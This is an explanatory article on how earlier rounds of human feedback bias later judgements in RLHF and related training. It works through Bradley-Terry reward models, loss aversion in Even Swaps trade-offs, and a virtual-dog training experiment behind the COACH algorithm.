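# Biases in repeated human feedback to AI systems

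## Repeated feedback, paths and reference points

In artificial intelligence, human feedback is what people report about a system's outputs so that later outputs will be better. The people who give it, called *raters* here, include paid annotators, trainers, testers and ordinary users. They usually give feedback more than once. An annotator works through a queue of answers, and a person who wants a decent cover letter may ask a chatbot to revise a draft five or six times. Each round consists of one output and the rater's response, and what happens in early rounds can change what a rater says in later ones.

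A rater might score a chatbot's successive drafts of a patient leaflet out of 100. The first draft is accurate but long. The rater gives it 60 and asks for something shorter. The second is shorter and gets 75. The third is shorter still and reads very well, but it no longer includes the warning about alcohol, and the rater gives it 55.

Earlier rounds could have influenced the score of 55 in several ways, even if the rater was conscientious. The request for brevity shaped the later drafts, so the rater never saw a long draft with better headings, which might have beaten all three. The second draft still had its warning, which made the third look worse by comparison. A rater who saw the third draft first might have noticed mainly how readable it was and given it 70. The rater had also already given scores of 60 and 75, and would try to score the next draft sensibly relative to them, whether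 or not they were well chosen.

### Ratings, comparisons and the reward model

The leaflet scores are ratings, which each score a single output. The main alternative is the pairwise comparison, in which the rater says which of two outputs is better. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a rating has no built-in reference point, so keeping the scale consistent is entirely up to the rater. In a comparison, each output serves as the baseline for the other. But a comparison also gives less information, because choosing between two drafts does not show how much better one is. According to Lambert, in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training language models, almost all developers nevertheless train on comparisons and keep ratings as secondary data.

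Developers use these answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a second model, called a reward model, to predict how highly people would judge any given output. They then adjust the original system by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes outputs with a high predicted reward more likely. In the general form that Kaufmann and colleagues describe, the cycle starts again with new outputs from the adjusted system. Feedback therefore repeats both within one rater's session and across the whole of training, and in both cases earlier answers help determine what raters look at next.

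To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually rely on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the hidden scores of the two outputs. The rater picks A half the time if the scores are equal, about 73% of the time if A is one point ahead, and about 88% of the time if A is two points ahead. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

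In the psychological account behind the formula, the rater has a fixed value for each output, perceives each value with random error, and picks the output whose value looks larger at that moment. If the errors are independent and follow a bell-like curve called the Gumbel distribution, the result is exactly the sigmoid. Each answer is then a noisy measurement of one stable preference, and more answers make the estimate more accurate. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, identifies a stronger assumption in how developers use the model, that answers from different raters, wordings and contexts are interchangeable, so one answer per pair is enough. The formula also has no term for what the rater saw earlier.

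Lambert argues that preferences drift during and after labelling, depend on framing, and are reduced to a single number. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) is more useful because it specifies when it is reasonable to assume that feedback reflects genuine preferences. The assumption holds well enough when raters agree on what they are judging, already have lasting views, and use an interface that records those views without distortion. Many comparisons between a clearly good answer and a clearly poor one plausibly meet these conditions, but judgements of harm, political neutrality or emotional support are much less likely to.

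### What counts as a path effect

Decision analysts, who use formal methods to help people with complicated choices, call the wider problem path dependence. *Path dependence in Operational Research* (Hämäläinen and Lahtinen, 2016) defines it as the impact of the path on the outcome of a process. Its list of steps on the path includes the order in which analysts specify and solve the parts of a model, and how they collect preferences.

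For AI feedback, the path is the sequence of questions, outputs and answers that leads to a given judgement or to the final result. A path effect is a difference in the result that the path causes when the options and the rater's underlying values stay the same. Because chance also changes scores, the definition compares averages. Suppose the result is f(X, V, p, e), where X is the available options, V is the rater's values, p is the path and e is chance. There is a path effect if, with X and V fixed, the average of f over e differs between path p and another path q.

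An order effect is a path effect in which the same items get different judgements when they appear in a different sequence. For example, there is an order effect if the third leaflet draft would average 70 when it came first and 55 when it came last. The draft with better headings, which never appeared, illustrates another kind of path effect, in which the two paths contain different items.

### Gains and losses from a moving level

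One way for a path to change a judgement is through the reference point, the level against which a person counts an outcome as a gain or a loss. The idea comes from prospect theory, an account of how people choose under risk. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect theory*, proposed that people attach value to gains and losses rather than to the final state in which they end up. They described a curve that flattens in both directions away from the reference point and is steeper on the side of losses. Its usual mathematical form has two branches:

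v(x) = x^α, if x ≥ 0

v(x) = −λ(−x)^β, if x < 0

The quantity x is the outcome minus the reference point. Exponents below 1 make each further point of gain or loss count for less than the one before. The multiplier λ expresses loss aversion, the extra weight of a loss over a gain of the same size. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, describe this as losses looming larger than gains. An online primer, Missing Chapters' *All Chapters*, gives their estimates as 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for λ.

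Suppose a draft's quality is 70 points. A rater who has got used to 60-point drafts sees it as a gain of 10, with a value of 10^0.88, or about 7.6. A rater who has got used to 80-point drafts sees it as a loss of 10, with a value of −2.25 × 7.6, or about −17.1. This path effect arises because earlier rounds have given the raters different reference points; the value function alone does not produce it here.

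These figures are only illustrative, because the estimates do not come from judgements of chatbot drafts. Even in the field where it originated, λ is disputed. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) reports that Walasek, Mullett and Stewart estimated λ at 1.31 across 17 studies of financial lotteries, while Neumann and Böckenholt estimated it at 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, across 33 studies of brand choice. A 2024 meta-analysis by Brown and colleagues produced an estimate higher than all of these but lower than Tversky and Kahneman's. With λ at 1.31, the loss in the example shrinks from 17.1 to about 9.9, which is close to the size of the gain.

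Reference points can also affect comparisons between drafts. If two drafts differ only in overall quality, a shared reference point cannot change which one is rated higher, because the value curve always rises. But drafts usually differ in more than one respect. Suppose draft A is 10 points more accurate than draft B, B is 10 points more concise than A, and the rater adds up the values. A rater who starts from B sees in A a gain of 7.6 for accuracy and a loss of 17.1 for concision, and so prefers B. A rater who starts from A prefers A for the same reason.

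### Noise, fatigue, learning and changes of mind

Scores also change for reasons other than path effects in this sense, and distinguishing these reasons is useful because their remedies differ.

Random error is the simplest reason repeated ratings differ. A rater who sees the same leaflet on two ordinary mornings gives it 68 and then 73, and might as easily have given it 73 and then 68. Researchers can measure this as response instability, the rate at which a person answers the same question differently when asked again. Random error has no direction, so averaging the ratings reduces it.

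Fatigue comes from the amount of work, whatever that work contained. After two hours the rater skims, and missing warnings slip through. Kaufmann and colleagues describe a common extension of the Bradley-Terry formula that can represent this: multiply the difference r(A) − r(B) by a precision factor, here called k. When k falls from 1 to 0.5, a one-point advantage for A yields a probability of 62% instead of 73%, and at zero the rater is tossing a coin. A lower k pulls every answer towards chance but never makes the worse output the favourite. A path effect can, because it changes the difference itself and may carry it past zero. (A tired rater who always clicks the left-hand option is a different matter: that error has a direction, and no value of k captures it.)

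Learning improves the judgement. By the tenth leaflet the rater has read the guidelines properly and knows that the alcohol warning is compulsory, so drafts without it score lower than they did that morning, and the later scores are the ones to keep. Such learning should also make raters who took different routes agree more, whereas a path effect leaves them in disagreement.

A real change of values is a different case. Suppose a rater's relative has a bad reaction to a medicine, and the rater from then on cares more about warnings than about readability. The new priority holds in other tasks and on other days, and the rater would defend it. A system that kept following the old preference would no longer be serving what the rater values.

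In real data, these causes are mixed together. Kaufmann and colleagues, following earlier work on surveys, use "ordering effects" broadly and list learning, changing preferences and varying effort as causes. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts labels that change over time under the single heading "annotator drift" and recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits. These show that a rater has drifted, but not why. To isolate a path effect, researchers need to compare raters who have done the same amount of work but were randomly assigned to see different things. Recording the rater's condition would also help. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) includes the rater's knowledge and exhaustion in a "feedback state" on which every answer depends, together with the state of the interface and of the system.

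### When there is no earlier preference to distort

The effects described so far assume that the rater already has a preference and that the path interferes with how they express it. Many psychologists doubt that people always have one. In *The Construction of Preference*, a 1995 review, Slovic argued that people often build preferences while they answer, out of whatever the question brings to mind. His main evidence is the preference reversal, in which people choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the one they turned down. Choosing and pricing should reveal the same preference, a principle called procedure invariance, but for many people they don't. Simon et al. (2008) summarise a large, related literature in which people are unsure what they prefer and change their preferences as they decide.

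Slovic opens with a joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls the pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic thinks the research supports the third umpire's position.

Where outputs have a true quality, feedback is biased if it differs systematically from the facts. Code runs or fails, and a leaflet contains the legally required warning or omits it. No such fact exists for the tone of a condolence letter, so if the third umpire is right, it is unclear what bias would mean there. Metz and colleagues concede that a true reward function might not exist where people can judge an output only by subjective and possibly inconsistent preferences.

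Consistency is a weaker standard. If two equivalent procedures produce different answers, the procedure is influencing the answers when it should not. This shows that there is a problem, but not which answer is wrong. When Slovic writes that people "overprice" a bet, for example, he means only that the price is high relative to their choices, and he does not treat the choices as the true preference.

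Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a third standard, based on what the answers vary with. A rater who prefers A to B in 75% of contexts, because different legitimate considerations come to mind in each, has a weak preference that developers can defensibly train on. (In the Bradley-Terry formula, it corresponds to a difference of about 1.1 points.) A model should not learn variation that follows surface wording or the order of presentation. This is probably the most workable meaning of bias for repeated feedback, but someone still has to decide which influences are legitimate, and the influence of earlier drafts is hard to classify. The second leaflet draft may have lowered the rater's score for the third through loss aversion, but it also showed the rater that a short leaflet can keep its warning, which is relevant. Given that information, 55 might be a better score than 70.

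The definition of a path effect still works with a small change. If the rater has no settled values to hold fixed, researchers can still assign similar raters to different paths at random and compare the results. This comparison can demonstrate the effect, but to correct it they also need one of the standards above.

### Systematic human error in alignment research

Research agendas in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, mostly treat human error as a problem of limited expertise. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) stress that supervision becomes harder as a system's abilities outgrow its overseer's. For sufficiently powerful systems, they plan to use AI to help with the judging rather than rely on human overseers alone.

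*Cognitive Science*, an agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, addresses the human side more directly. It asks how developers can train a safe model when raters introduce "systematic error" through limited attention, cognitive biases, flawed reasoning or moral blind spots. It assumes that the quality of an output is knowable in theory, even if nobody can discern it at once. The remedies it proposes to study include weighting answers by the rater's confidence, pooling several raters, letting them discuss a case first and giving them more time. Pooling helps only with errors that the raters do not share. Almost all of the agenda's questions treat a judgement as a single event. It comes closest to considering a series of judgements in its plans for human auditors, who may watch a long stream of harmless cases while waiting for a rare dangerous one. The concern there is that their attention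 will lapse, and none of the questions cover raters whose standards have shifted because of the outputs they have already seen.

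## A decision-analysis experiment in which the path changed the choice

To demonstrate a path effect, researchers need to vary the route to a decision while keeping the options the same. This is rarely possible with feedback to a chatbot, because each comment changes the next draft. The Even Swaps method from decision analysis is well suited to it. The user answers a series of small questions about trade-offs, and many different series should lead to the same choice. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016), in *Path dependence and biases in the even swaps decision analysis method*, found that the choice can depend on which series the user follows.

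### How Even Swaps works

John Hammond, Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa described the method in 1998, for choices in which each option is better in some respects and worse in others. The user puts the options and their attributes (rent, commuting time and so on) in a table and then shrinks the table:

1. Cross out any option that another option equals or beats on every attribute.
2. Pick an attribute and imagine changing it in one option until it matches the others.
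3. Decide what change in a second attribute would exactly make up for that, and write both changes into the table.
4. Once all the options have the same value for an attribute, ignore it. Go back to step 1, and stop when one option is left or when the options differ in one attribute only.

The change and its compensation together are an even swap. The altered option is imaginary, but it should be worth exactly as much to the user as the real one it replaces. If that holds for every swap, the last comparison also gives the right answer for the original options, whichever swaps the user made.

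With two flats, the user can alter either one, deal with the attributes in any order, and state the compensation in euros, minutes or square metres. Analysts usually settle some of these choices in advance. In *A Systemic Perspective on Bias Mitigation in Decision Analysis*, Lahtinen, Hämäläinen and Jenytin work through a choice of office from Hammond, Keeney and Raiffa's textbook. The user alters the other offices to match a fixed reference office, Lombard, first on commuting time, then on office services, and so on, and states every compensation in terms of how easily clients can reach the office. Software can also guide the path. *A Preference Programming Approach to Make the Even Swaps Method Even Easier* presents a way to model the user's preferences during the process and suggest attributes for the next swap. The path would not affect the result if people's answers were accurate.

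### Two flats and a loss-averse tenant

Suppose a tenant is choosing between these two flats:

| | Flat A | Flat B |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per month | €800 | €825 |
| Commute | 50 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Floor area | 45 m² | 40 m² |

The 20-minute difference in commute is truly worth €40 a month to the tenant, and so is the 5 m² difference in floor area. These cancel out, so A is better by the €25 difference in rent.

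The tenant is also loss-averse and gives whatever gets worse in a swap 1.5 times its proper weight. The tenant therefore asks for a rent cut of €60 (40 × 1.5) to accept a longer commute or a smaller flat, but will pay only €26.70 more (40 ÷ 1.5) for a shorter commute or a larger flat, because the extra rent is then the loss.

If the tenant makes both swaps in flat B, B's commute first goes from 30 minutes to 50, a loss, so its rent falls by €60 to €765. Then its floor area goes from 40 m² to 45 m², a gain, so its rent rises by €26.70 to €791.70. The flats now differ only in rent, and B is €8.30 cheaper than A, so the tenant takes B, even though it is the worse flat.

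If the tenant makes both swaps in A instead, A's shorter commute adds €26.70 to its rent and its smaller floor area subtracts €60. A's rent comes to €766.70, against €825 for B, so the same tenant now chooses A by a margin of €58.30.

| Swaps | Final rent of A | Final rent of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both in B | €800.00 | €791.70 | B wins by €8.30 |
| Both in A | €766.70 | €825.00 | A wins by €58.30 |
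| Commute in B, floor area in A | €740.00 | €765.00 | A wins by €25 |
| Commute in A, floor area in B | €826.70 | €851.70 | A wins by €25 |

With one swap in each flat, the tenant gets the true margin of €25, even though every single answer is still wrong.

This is a path effect because the result depends on which flat the tenant changes. It is not an order effect, since a tenant who makes both swaps in B arrives at €791.70 whether the commute or the floor area comes first.

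### Why the errors add up on one path and cancel on another

Let v be the true worth of a difference and L the factor by which the tenant overweights a loss. A swap leaves the altered flat too cheap whether it makes the flat worse or better. When the flat gets worse, the tenant asks for Lv instead of v, so the rent falls by (L − 1)v too much, or €20 here. When the flat gets better, the tenant pays v/L instead of v, so the rent rises by (1 − 1/L)v too little, or €13.30.

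So each swap favours the flat where the tenant makes it. Two swaps in B favour B by 20 + 13.30 = €33.30, which is more than A's true lead of €25. Two swaps in A add the same amount to A's lead. One swap in each flat favours both equally, so the errors cancel out.

The office example shows why this could be a problem in ordinary use. When Lombard is the fixed reference, the user makes every swap in some other office, so loss aversion favours all of Lombard's competitors. Lahtinen and colleagues warn that bias can accumulate this way when one original option supplies the reference point for every attribute. The bias can therefore arise even when the user keeps a fixed reference in order to be careful.

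Whether the errors build up enough to reverse the choice depends on L and on A's true lead. In the flat example, B wins on the worst path only if L is above about 1.36. At 1.31, which Walasek, Mullett and Stewart estimated from financial lotteries, A would still win by about €3. If A's true lead were €50, L would have to be much higher than 1.5 for B to win. Accumulated errors are therefore most likely to reverse the choice when the options are close, though choosing the wrong option then also loses less money.

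The two errors also cancel completely only if the two differences are worth the same. If the commute were worth €60 and the floor area €20, a tenant who altered the commute in B and the floor area in A would overcompensate B by €30 and A by €10, leaving B with an undeserved advantage of €20. Spreading the swaps over both flats still helps, but it doesn't guarantee the right answer.

### The unit of the answer

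Loss aversion is one of two biases that affect Even Swaps. The other is measuring-stick bias, also known as scale compatibility. The user states the compensation in one attribute, which decision analysts call the measuring stick, and gives that attribute extra weight because the answer must be stated in it. The preference reversals in Slovic's review may have a similar cause. Because a price is stated in money, people may give more weight to the money a bet could win when they price the bet than when they choose between bets.

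Suppose a second tenant has no loss aversion but gives the measuring stick 1.3 times its proper weight. Saving a minute of commuting is truly worth €2 to this tenant. Flat C is €50 cheaper than flat D, but D's commute is 28 minutes shorter, which is worth €56, so D is better by €6.

An analyst working in euros asks the tenant how much 28 minutes are worth. The accurate answer is €56, but the tenant gives euros too much weight when answering in euros, and says 56 ÷ 1.3, or about €43. That is less than the €50 C saves, so C wins. An analyst working in minutes asks how many minutes would make up for €50. The accurate answer is 25, but the tenant now gives minutes too much weight and says 25 ÷ 1.3, or about 19. D's commute is 28 minutes shorter, so D wins easily. The bias favours whichever flat is better on the attribute used as the unit, so the analyst's choice of unit can determine which flat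 wins.

Jenytin (2016), in *Simulaatiotutkimus kognitiivisten vinoumien vaikutuksesta Even Swaps –menetelmässä*, slides for a thesis that Lahtinen supervised, puts both biases and random error into one model. The user's answer, per unit of change in the other attribute, is:

(w_k × L) / (w_m × S) × e, if the other attribute gets worse

w_k / (w_m × S × L) × e, if the other attribute gets better

Here w_k is the true weight of the attribute the user is changing, w_m is the true weight of the measuring stick, S is the measuring-stick factor, L is the loss factor, and e is a random error. When L is 1.5 and S and e are both 1, the formulas give the first tenant's €60 and €26.70.

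Setting S to 1.3 as well lowers these answers to about €46 and €21. With both swaps in flat B, B wins by only about 60 cents instead of €8.30. Measuring-stick bias shrinks every euro amount the tenant names, including the errors caused by loss aversion. Removing one bias could therefore make a result worse if the two had been offsetting each other.

Measuring-stick bias can accumulate too. In slides on path dependence, Hämäläinen and Lahtinen imagine a person who cares equally about three attributes but gives double weight to whichever attribute serves as the measuring stick. The person judges the first attribute to be twice as important as the second, and the second twice as important as the third. An analyst who combines these answers gets weights of 4:2:1 instead of the correct 1:1:1. Each answer is off by a factor of two, but the resulting comparison between the first and third attributes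 is off by a factor of four.

A third question, comparing the third attribute with the first, gives another ratio of 2. The three answers are inconsistent, because the ratios should multiply to 1 but multiply to 8. If the analyst spreads the discrepancy evenly across them, each ratio shrinks from 2 to 1, which recovers the true weights. The bias in the last answer runs in the opposite direction to the accumulated error, although the person is as biased as before. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen also suggest procedures for Even Swaps in which biases cancel out.

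### What the experiment found

The flats and weights are invented, with known true values. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen tested whether real people behave this way. In their experiment, different paths through Even Swaps systematically led to different choices. They attribute this to the accumulated effect of successive biased swaps, and trace the bias in those swaps to loss aversion and measuring-stick bias. They also estimated the size of both biases.

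The abstract reports these findings without figures, omitting the number of participants, how many chose each option on each path, and the two estimates. It also doesn't say what the options or paths were. The result is good evidence that biased swaps can add up to a different choice, but it doesn't show how often this happens or how large the biases are.

Even without the figures, the design is useful because it covers more than one step. Lahtinen and colleagues complain that behavioural experiments have mostly studied single steps in isolation, and that taking even students through whole procedures repeatedly is very cumbersome. A single-step experiment can show that a tenant asks €60 where €40 would be right, but not whether the next answer will add to that mistake or undo it.

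*Loss Aversion and Scale Compatibility in Two-Attribute Trade-Offs (2002)* measured both biases together in medical decisions, with a design meant to be less likely to provoke inconsistent answers, and also found significant evidence of each. Their strength varied from one trade-off to another, whereas the flat example uses a single L for commuting and floor area. If people are much more averse to losing space than to losing time, a path that seems balanced when calculated that way will not be balanced in practice.

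A real participant's true value for a commute can't be observed, but one way to estimate these biases is to ask for the same trade-off in both directions. The first tenant asks €60 for a loss and pays €26.70 for the matching gain. Under Jenytin's model, the ratio of the two answers is L², which is 2.25, so L is 1.5. The square root of their product is 40, the unbiased value. This works only if the model is right, and in particular if the tenant has one underlying value that loss aversion distorts equally in both directions. A tenant who builds the preference while answering, as Slovic describes, would also give two numbers, and the formula would still produce a "true" value from them, even though the tenant had no such value before the questions.

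The best estimates of how often the accumulated errors change a choice come from a simulation by Lahtinen and colleagues. It assumed values of S between 1.1 and 1.5 and of L between 1 and 1.4, and added random error in half of the settings. The tables had three, five or eight attributes and two, five or eight options. The ordinary method with a fixed reference option led to the same choice as an unbiased process in 86% of cases. Bias, random error or both changed the choice in the other 14%. That is a fairly modest rate of failure, but it depends on assumed biases and randomly generated options, and real shortlists may contain closely matched options more often than random ones.

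### Could it all be random error?

Perhaps participants on different paths made different choices just because their answers were noisy. Each swap in a series adds another chance of error.

In the flat example, noise alone would often lead to the wrong choice, but equally often on every path. Suppose an unbiased tenant's answers average €40, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of €20. After two swaps, A's final lead would have a standard deviation of about €28 around the true €25. B would then win by mistake about 19% of the time on every path in the table, because an unbiased tenant's errors don't depend on which flat the tenant is altering.

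With loss aversion added and the noise left as it was, the paths separate:

| Swaps | Noise only: B wins | Noise and loss aversion: B wins |
|---|---|---|
| Both in B | 19% | 62% |
| Both in A | 19% | 2% |
| One in each | 19% | 19% |

Noise makes the effect of bias harder to see, but it doesn't create the gap between the first two rows. The word "systematically" in the report of the experiment is important because random errors have no preferred direction, so they should not keep sending people on one path towards the same option.

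A difference between two paths does not by itself rule out random error, though, because paths can differ in how noisy they are. A path with eight such swaps would have twice the spread of a path with two, and noise alone would then make B win about 33% of the time instead of 19%. Some questions may also be harder than others. Jenytin (2016) notes in slides on the finished thesis, *Simulaatiotutkimus kognitiivisten vinoumien vaikutuksen vähentämisestä Even Swaps –menetelmässä*, that people who can't use the measuring stick they would like may be less certain of their answers.

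But noise of this kind, like a tired rater's lower precision, can't make the worse option the favourite, as happens in the 62% case. The strongest test would use paths of equal length, predict from the biases which option each path should favour, and repeat some of the swaps to measure how unstable the responses are. The abstract mentions no repeated questions. Still, random error is a poor explanation of the pattern, though it probably affected some participants' choices. It would have to produce both the direction of the choices and the bias in the individual swaps, which both fit Lahtinen and Hämäläinen's explanation.

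It is unclear how much of this applies to AI feedback, because nobody in the experiment judged an AI system's output, and raters seldom say exactly how many extra words they would accept to have a missing warning added. But people who revise one draft repeatedly also tend to judge each change against its current version, and an interface that asks for answers in one unit may give that unit extra weight. Neither the raters nor the developers would notice anything wrong if they looked at the answers one at a time.

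### Path dependence in modelling more widely

Hämäläinen and Lahtinen use the term "path dependence" to cover more than biased answers. They list seven drivers that can make the results of operational research (the use of mathematical models to solve practical problems) depend on the path: the systems involved, learning, procedure, behaviour, motivation, uncertainty and the external environment.

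Even Swaps involves both behaviour and procedure. Behaviour includes individuals' biases, such as reluctance to give up a model after spending months on it, while procedure includes the order of the steps and how analysts divide a problem into parts. In their conference poster *Path Dependence in Systems Analysis*, Hämäläinen and Lahtinen observe that people easily pay more attention to whatever they consider first.

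Other causes of path dependence come from working in groups and for clients. Members of a modelling team can talk themselves into defending "our" model. An expert may steer towards the result a client wants, sometimes without admitting it to themselves. The system under study can also make an early step hard to undo. Lahtinen and Hämäläinen (2016), in *Managing path dependence in innovation and policy*, compare this with the economics of technology, where an inferior product can become dominant because of its early history. They give the QWERTY keyboard as an example.

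The list is very broad because it includes learning, uncertainty and changes in the outside world. Modellers who learn something may rightly change course, although they often find it difficult to unlearn their first approach. When several assumptions are defensible, there may be no single right path. If the world changes during a project, the same path can lead to a different result next year, but this would not be a path effect in the sense used for the flats, where the options and the tenant's values stay the same. Such a broad list is useful to a team checking what could go wrong, but less useful to a researcher who wants to know what caused a particular difference.

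Following good practice does not remove the problem, because teams can carry out the same recommended procedure in different ways. Hämäläinen and Lahtinen suggest having independent teams work on the same problem, or appointing a second team to challenge the first team's assumptions. They also recommend setting checkpoints in advance where the team can change direction. Lahtinen, Guillaume and Hämäläinen, in *The path perspective on modelling projects*, add that a project should keep some resources in reserve for starting again. These measures take more resources than asking a tenant to alter the other flat. They are also meant for errors that nobody has identified yet, whereas a path on which biases cancel requires analysts to understand the biases well.

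Lahtinen and Hämäläinen consider the effects of the path a risk when a model is supposed to find the best option or advise on an important policy. When the aim is to understand a problem, they think trying several paths can help, since two teams may start from the same place and reach the same result but learn different things on the way.

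## Training a virtual dog: feedback judged against past behaviour

In Even Swaps, the options stay the same while the user works through them, but an AI agent in training is supposed to change, so its earlier behaviour is an obvious standard for judging its latest attempt. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether trainers use that standard by asking people to train a virtual dog. They found that trainers could praise or punish the same step, depending on how the dog had behaved before.

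The "policy" in the title is the agent's probability of taking each possible action in each situation. Feedback is policy-dependent if it depends on how the agent has been behaving as well as on the action. Earlier methods for training agents by hand mostly assumed that feedback depends only on the action.

### The experiment

The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They had to teach the dog to cross a grid to a yellow tile as fast as possible without stepping on green tiles. Before training, they saw examples of three kinds of behaviour:

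- A "bad" dog walked straight through the green tiles.
- An "alright" dog went left, then up, then to the goal. It avoided the green tiles but took longer than necessary.
- A "good" dog took the shortest route that avoided the green tiles.

The researchers also told each trainer that, because of earlier training, their own dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task.

After every step, the trainer responded with a slider. Its labels included scolding and a mild electric shock on one side, and praise and treats on the other. The slider always started in the middle. The researchers coded the responses from −50 to 50, with 0 for "Do Nothing".

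Each trainer watched three episodes in which the dog went from the same starting tile to the goal. In the first two, the dog behaved as the trainer had been led to expect. In the third, every dog was "alright". The researchers had programmed all the moves in advance, so the feedback did not change them. They then compared how the three groups responded to the dog's first step in the third episode, a step that was the same for every group.

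| Behaviour in the first two episodes | Mean response | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

Trainers tended to reward the step if their dog had been bad and to punish it otherwise. The means for the "bad" and "alright" groups were 28 points apart, more than a quarter of the slider's range. The "bad" group differed significantly from each of the other two (p < 0.01 after correction for multiple comparisons), but the "alright" and "good" groups did not differ reliably.

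This is a path effect, because the step and the goal were the same and only the history differed. It is also better evidence than earlier studies provided, which found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on but left open whether they were just getting tired. Here, all the trainers had already sat through two episodes, so tiredness cannot explain the difference between the groups.

Trainers disagreed a lot, which the averages don't show. In the "bad" group, half the trainers gave the step 24 or more, but the mean was only 9.8, so the other half must have averaged about −4 or lower. Some trainers therefore punished the step even though it was an improvement. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, so it is hard to judge how precise the three means are.

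### What changed the trainers' standard?

In this design, what trainers were told about their dog always matched what they saw it do. Trainers in the "bad" group heard that their dog was bad and then watched it behave badly twice. Either the description or the behaviour could explain their generosity. To separate the two, researchers could tell some trainers that their dog was bad and then show them two "alright" episodes.

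If the description causes the effect, AI developers could remove much of it by not telling raters which version of a system they are judging. That would not help if the effect comes from what raters have seen for themselves.

The groups may also have differed in how well their training seemed to be working. A trainer with a bad dog had probably scolded it for walking on green tiles and then saw it take a different route. A trainer with an alright dog saw the same detour for the third time, whatever feedback they had given. Only the first dog appeared to be learning, which could explain why its trainers gave praise while the "alright" group was harsh.

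That harshness is a problem for the simplest explanation, that trainers use the dog's past behaviour as their reference point. The third episode would then be a gain for the "bad" group, no change for the "alright" group and a loss for the "good" group, so the "good" group should have been the harshest. Loss aversion would make the drop from "alright" to "good" larger. But the "alright" group had the lowest mean. The difference of 7.5 points could easily be chance, given standard deviations above 20, but there is no sign of the predicted drop.

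This doesn't rule out loss aversion, because the loss was smaller than the gain. The dog gained by starting to obey a rule, to stay off green tiles, but lost only by switching from the shortest route to a slightly longer one. The experiment may have been too small to detect a reaction to such a minor loss.

Two other explanations fit all three means better. Trainers may have judged the step mainly against the route they wanted, which all of them had seen, and given extra credit for improvement. Both the "alright" and "good" groups would then punish a step in the wrong direction. Alternatively, trainers may have judged the step against what they expected the dog to do next. After two rounds of training, they may have expected an alright dog to do better, and so been about as disappointed as the trainers of good dogs. Both explanations were devised after the results were known, and the data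 cannot separate them. Asking trainers to predict the dog's next step before they saw it would test the second explanation.

### The advantage function

MacGlashan and colleagues model policy-dependent feedback with a quantity from reinforcement learning called the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the situation and a is an action. Q(s, a) is the total future reward the agent can expect if it takes action a now and then behaves as usual. V(s) is the total it can expect if it behaves as usual from the start, which is the average of the Q values weighted by how often the agent takes each action. The advantage is therefore how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

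Suppose the agent has three actions, worth 0, 5 and 10. In an earlier version of the paper, MacGlashan and colleagues work through a similar case with symbols instead of numbers. They assume the agent already behaves perfectly in every other situation, so the actions' values stay fixed while its habit in this situation changes.

| Agent's habit | V | Advantage of worst action (0) | Advantage of middle action (5) | Advantage of best action (10) |
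|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
| Takes the middle action | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Takes the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

The middle action is always worth 5, but its feedback is +5 when the agent habitually takes the worst action and −5 when it habitually takes the best. If the agent takes the best action with probability p and the worst one otherwise, V is 10p and the feedback for the middle action is 5 − 10p. This becomes negative once the agent takes the best action more than half the time.

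The table also matches three practices that trainers learn in behaviour analysis, the study of how rewards and punishments change behaviour. Trainers praise a good action less as it becomes routine, as in the last column. They give larger rewards for larger improvements, as in the top row. They also reward an imperfect action while it is still an improvement, then punish it once the learner can do better, as in the middle column.

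The virtual dog's "alright" behaviour corresponds to the middle action, so the advantage function predicts positive feedback from the "bad" group, none from the "alright" group and negative feedback from the "good" group. Feedback from the "bad" and "good" groups had the predicted sign, but the "alright" group's mean was −18.3, significantly below zero (p < 0.01).

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extends the 2017 work, starts from the idea that human feedback can serve as an unbiased estimate of the advantage function. The dog experiment does not support a claim that strong, because unbiased feedback would have averaged about zero in the "alright" group, unless the trainers were wrong about what the dog usually did. MacGlashan and colleagues recommend studying how people picture an agent's policy and how that picture differs from the real one.

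### How COACH learns from relative feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm for this kind of feedback and called it COACH, for Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans. In an ordinary actor-critic algorithm, one component, the actor, chooses actions. Another, the critic, estimates how much better or worse things went than expected, which is an estimate of the advantage. In COACH, the human trainer replaces the critic:

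1. The agent chooses an action a in situation s, using its current probabilities π(s, a).
2. The trainer responds with a number f, which can be positive, negative or zero.
3. The algorithm changes the agent's parameters by α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a).

The learning rate α sets the size of the change, and ∇π(s, a) is the direction that makes the action more likely. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the agent trying some actions more often than others. Positive feedback makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and zero feedback leaves its probability unchanged.

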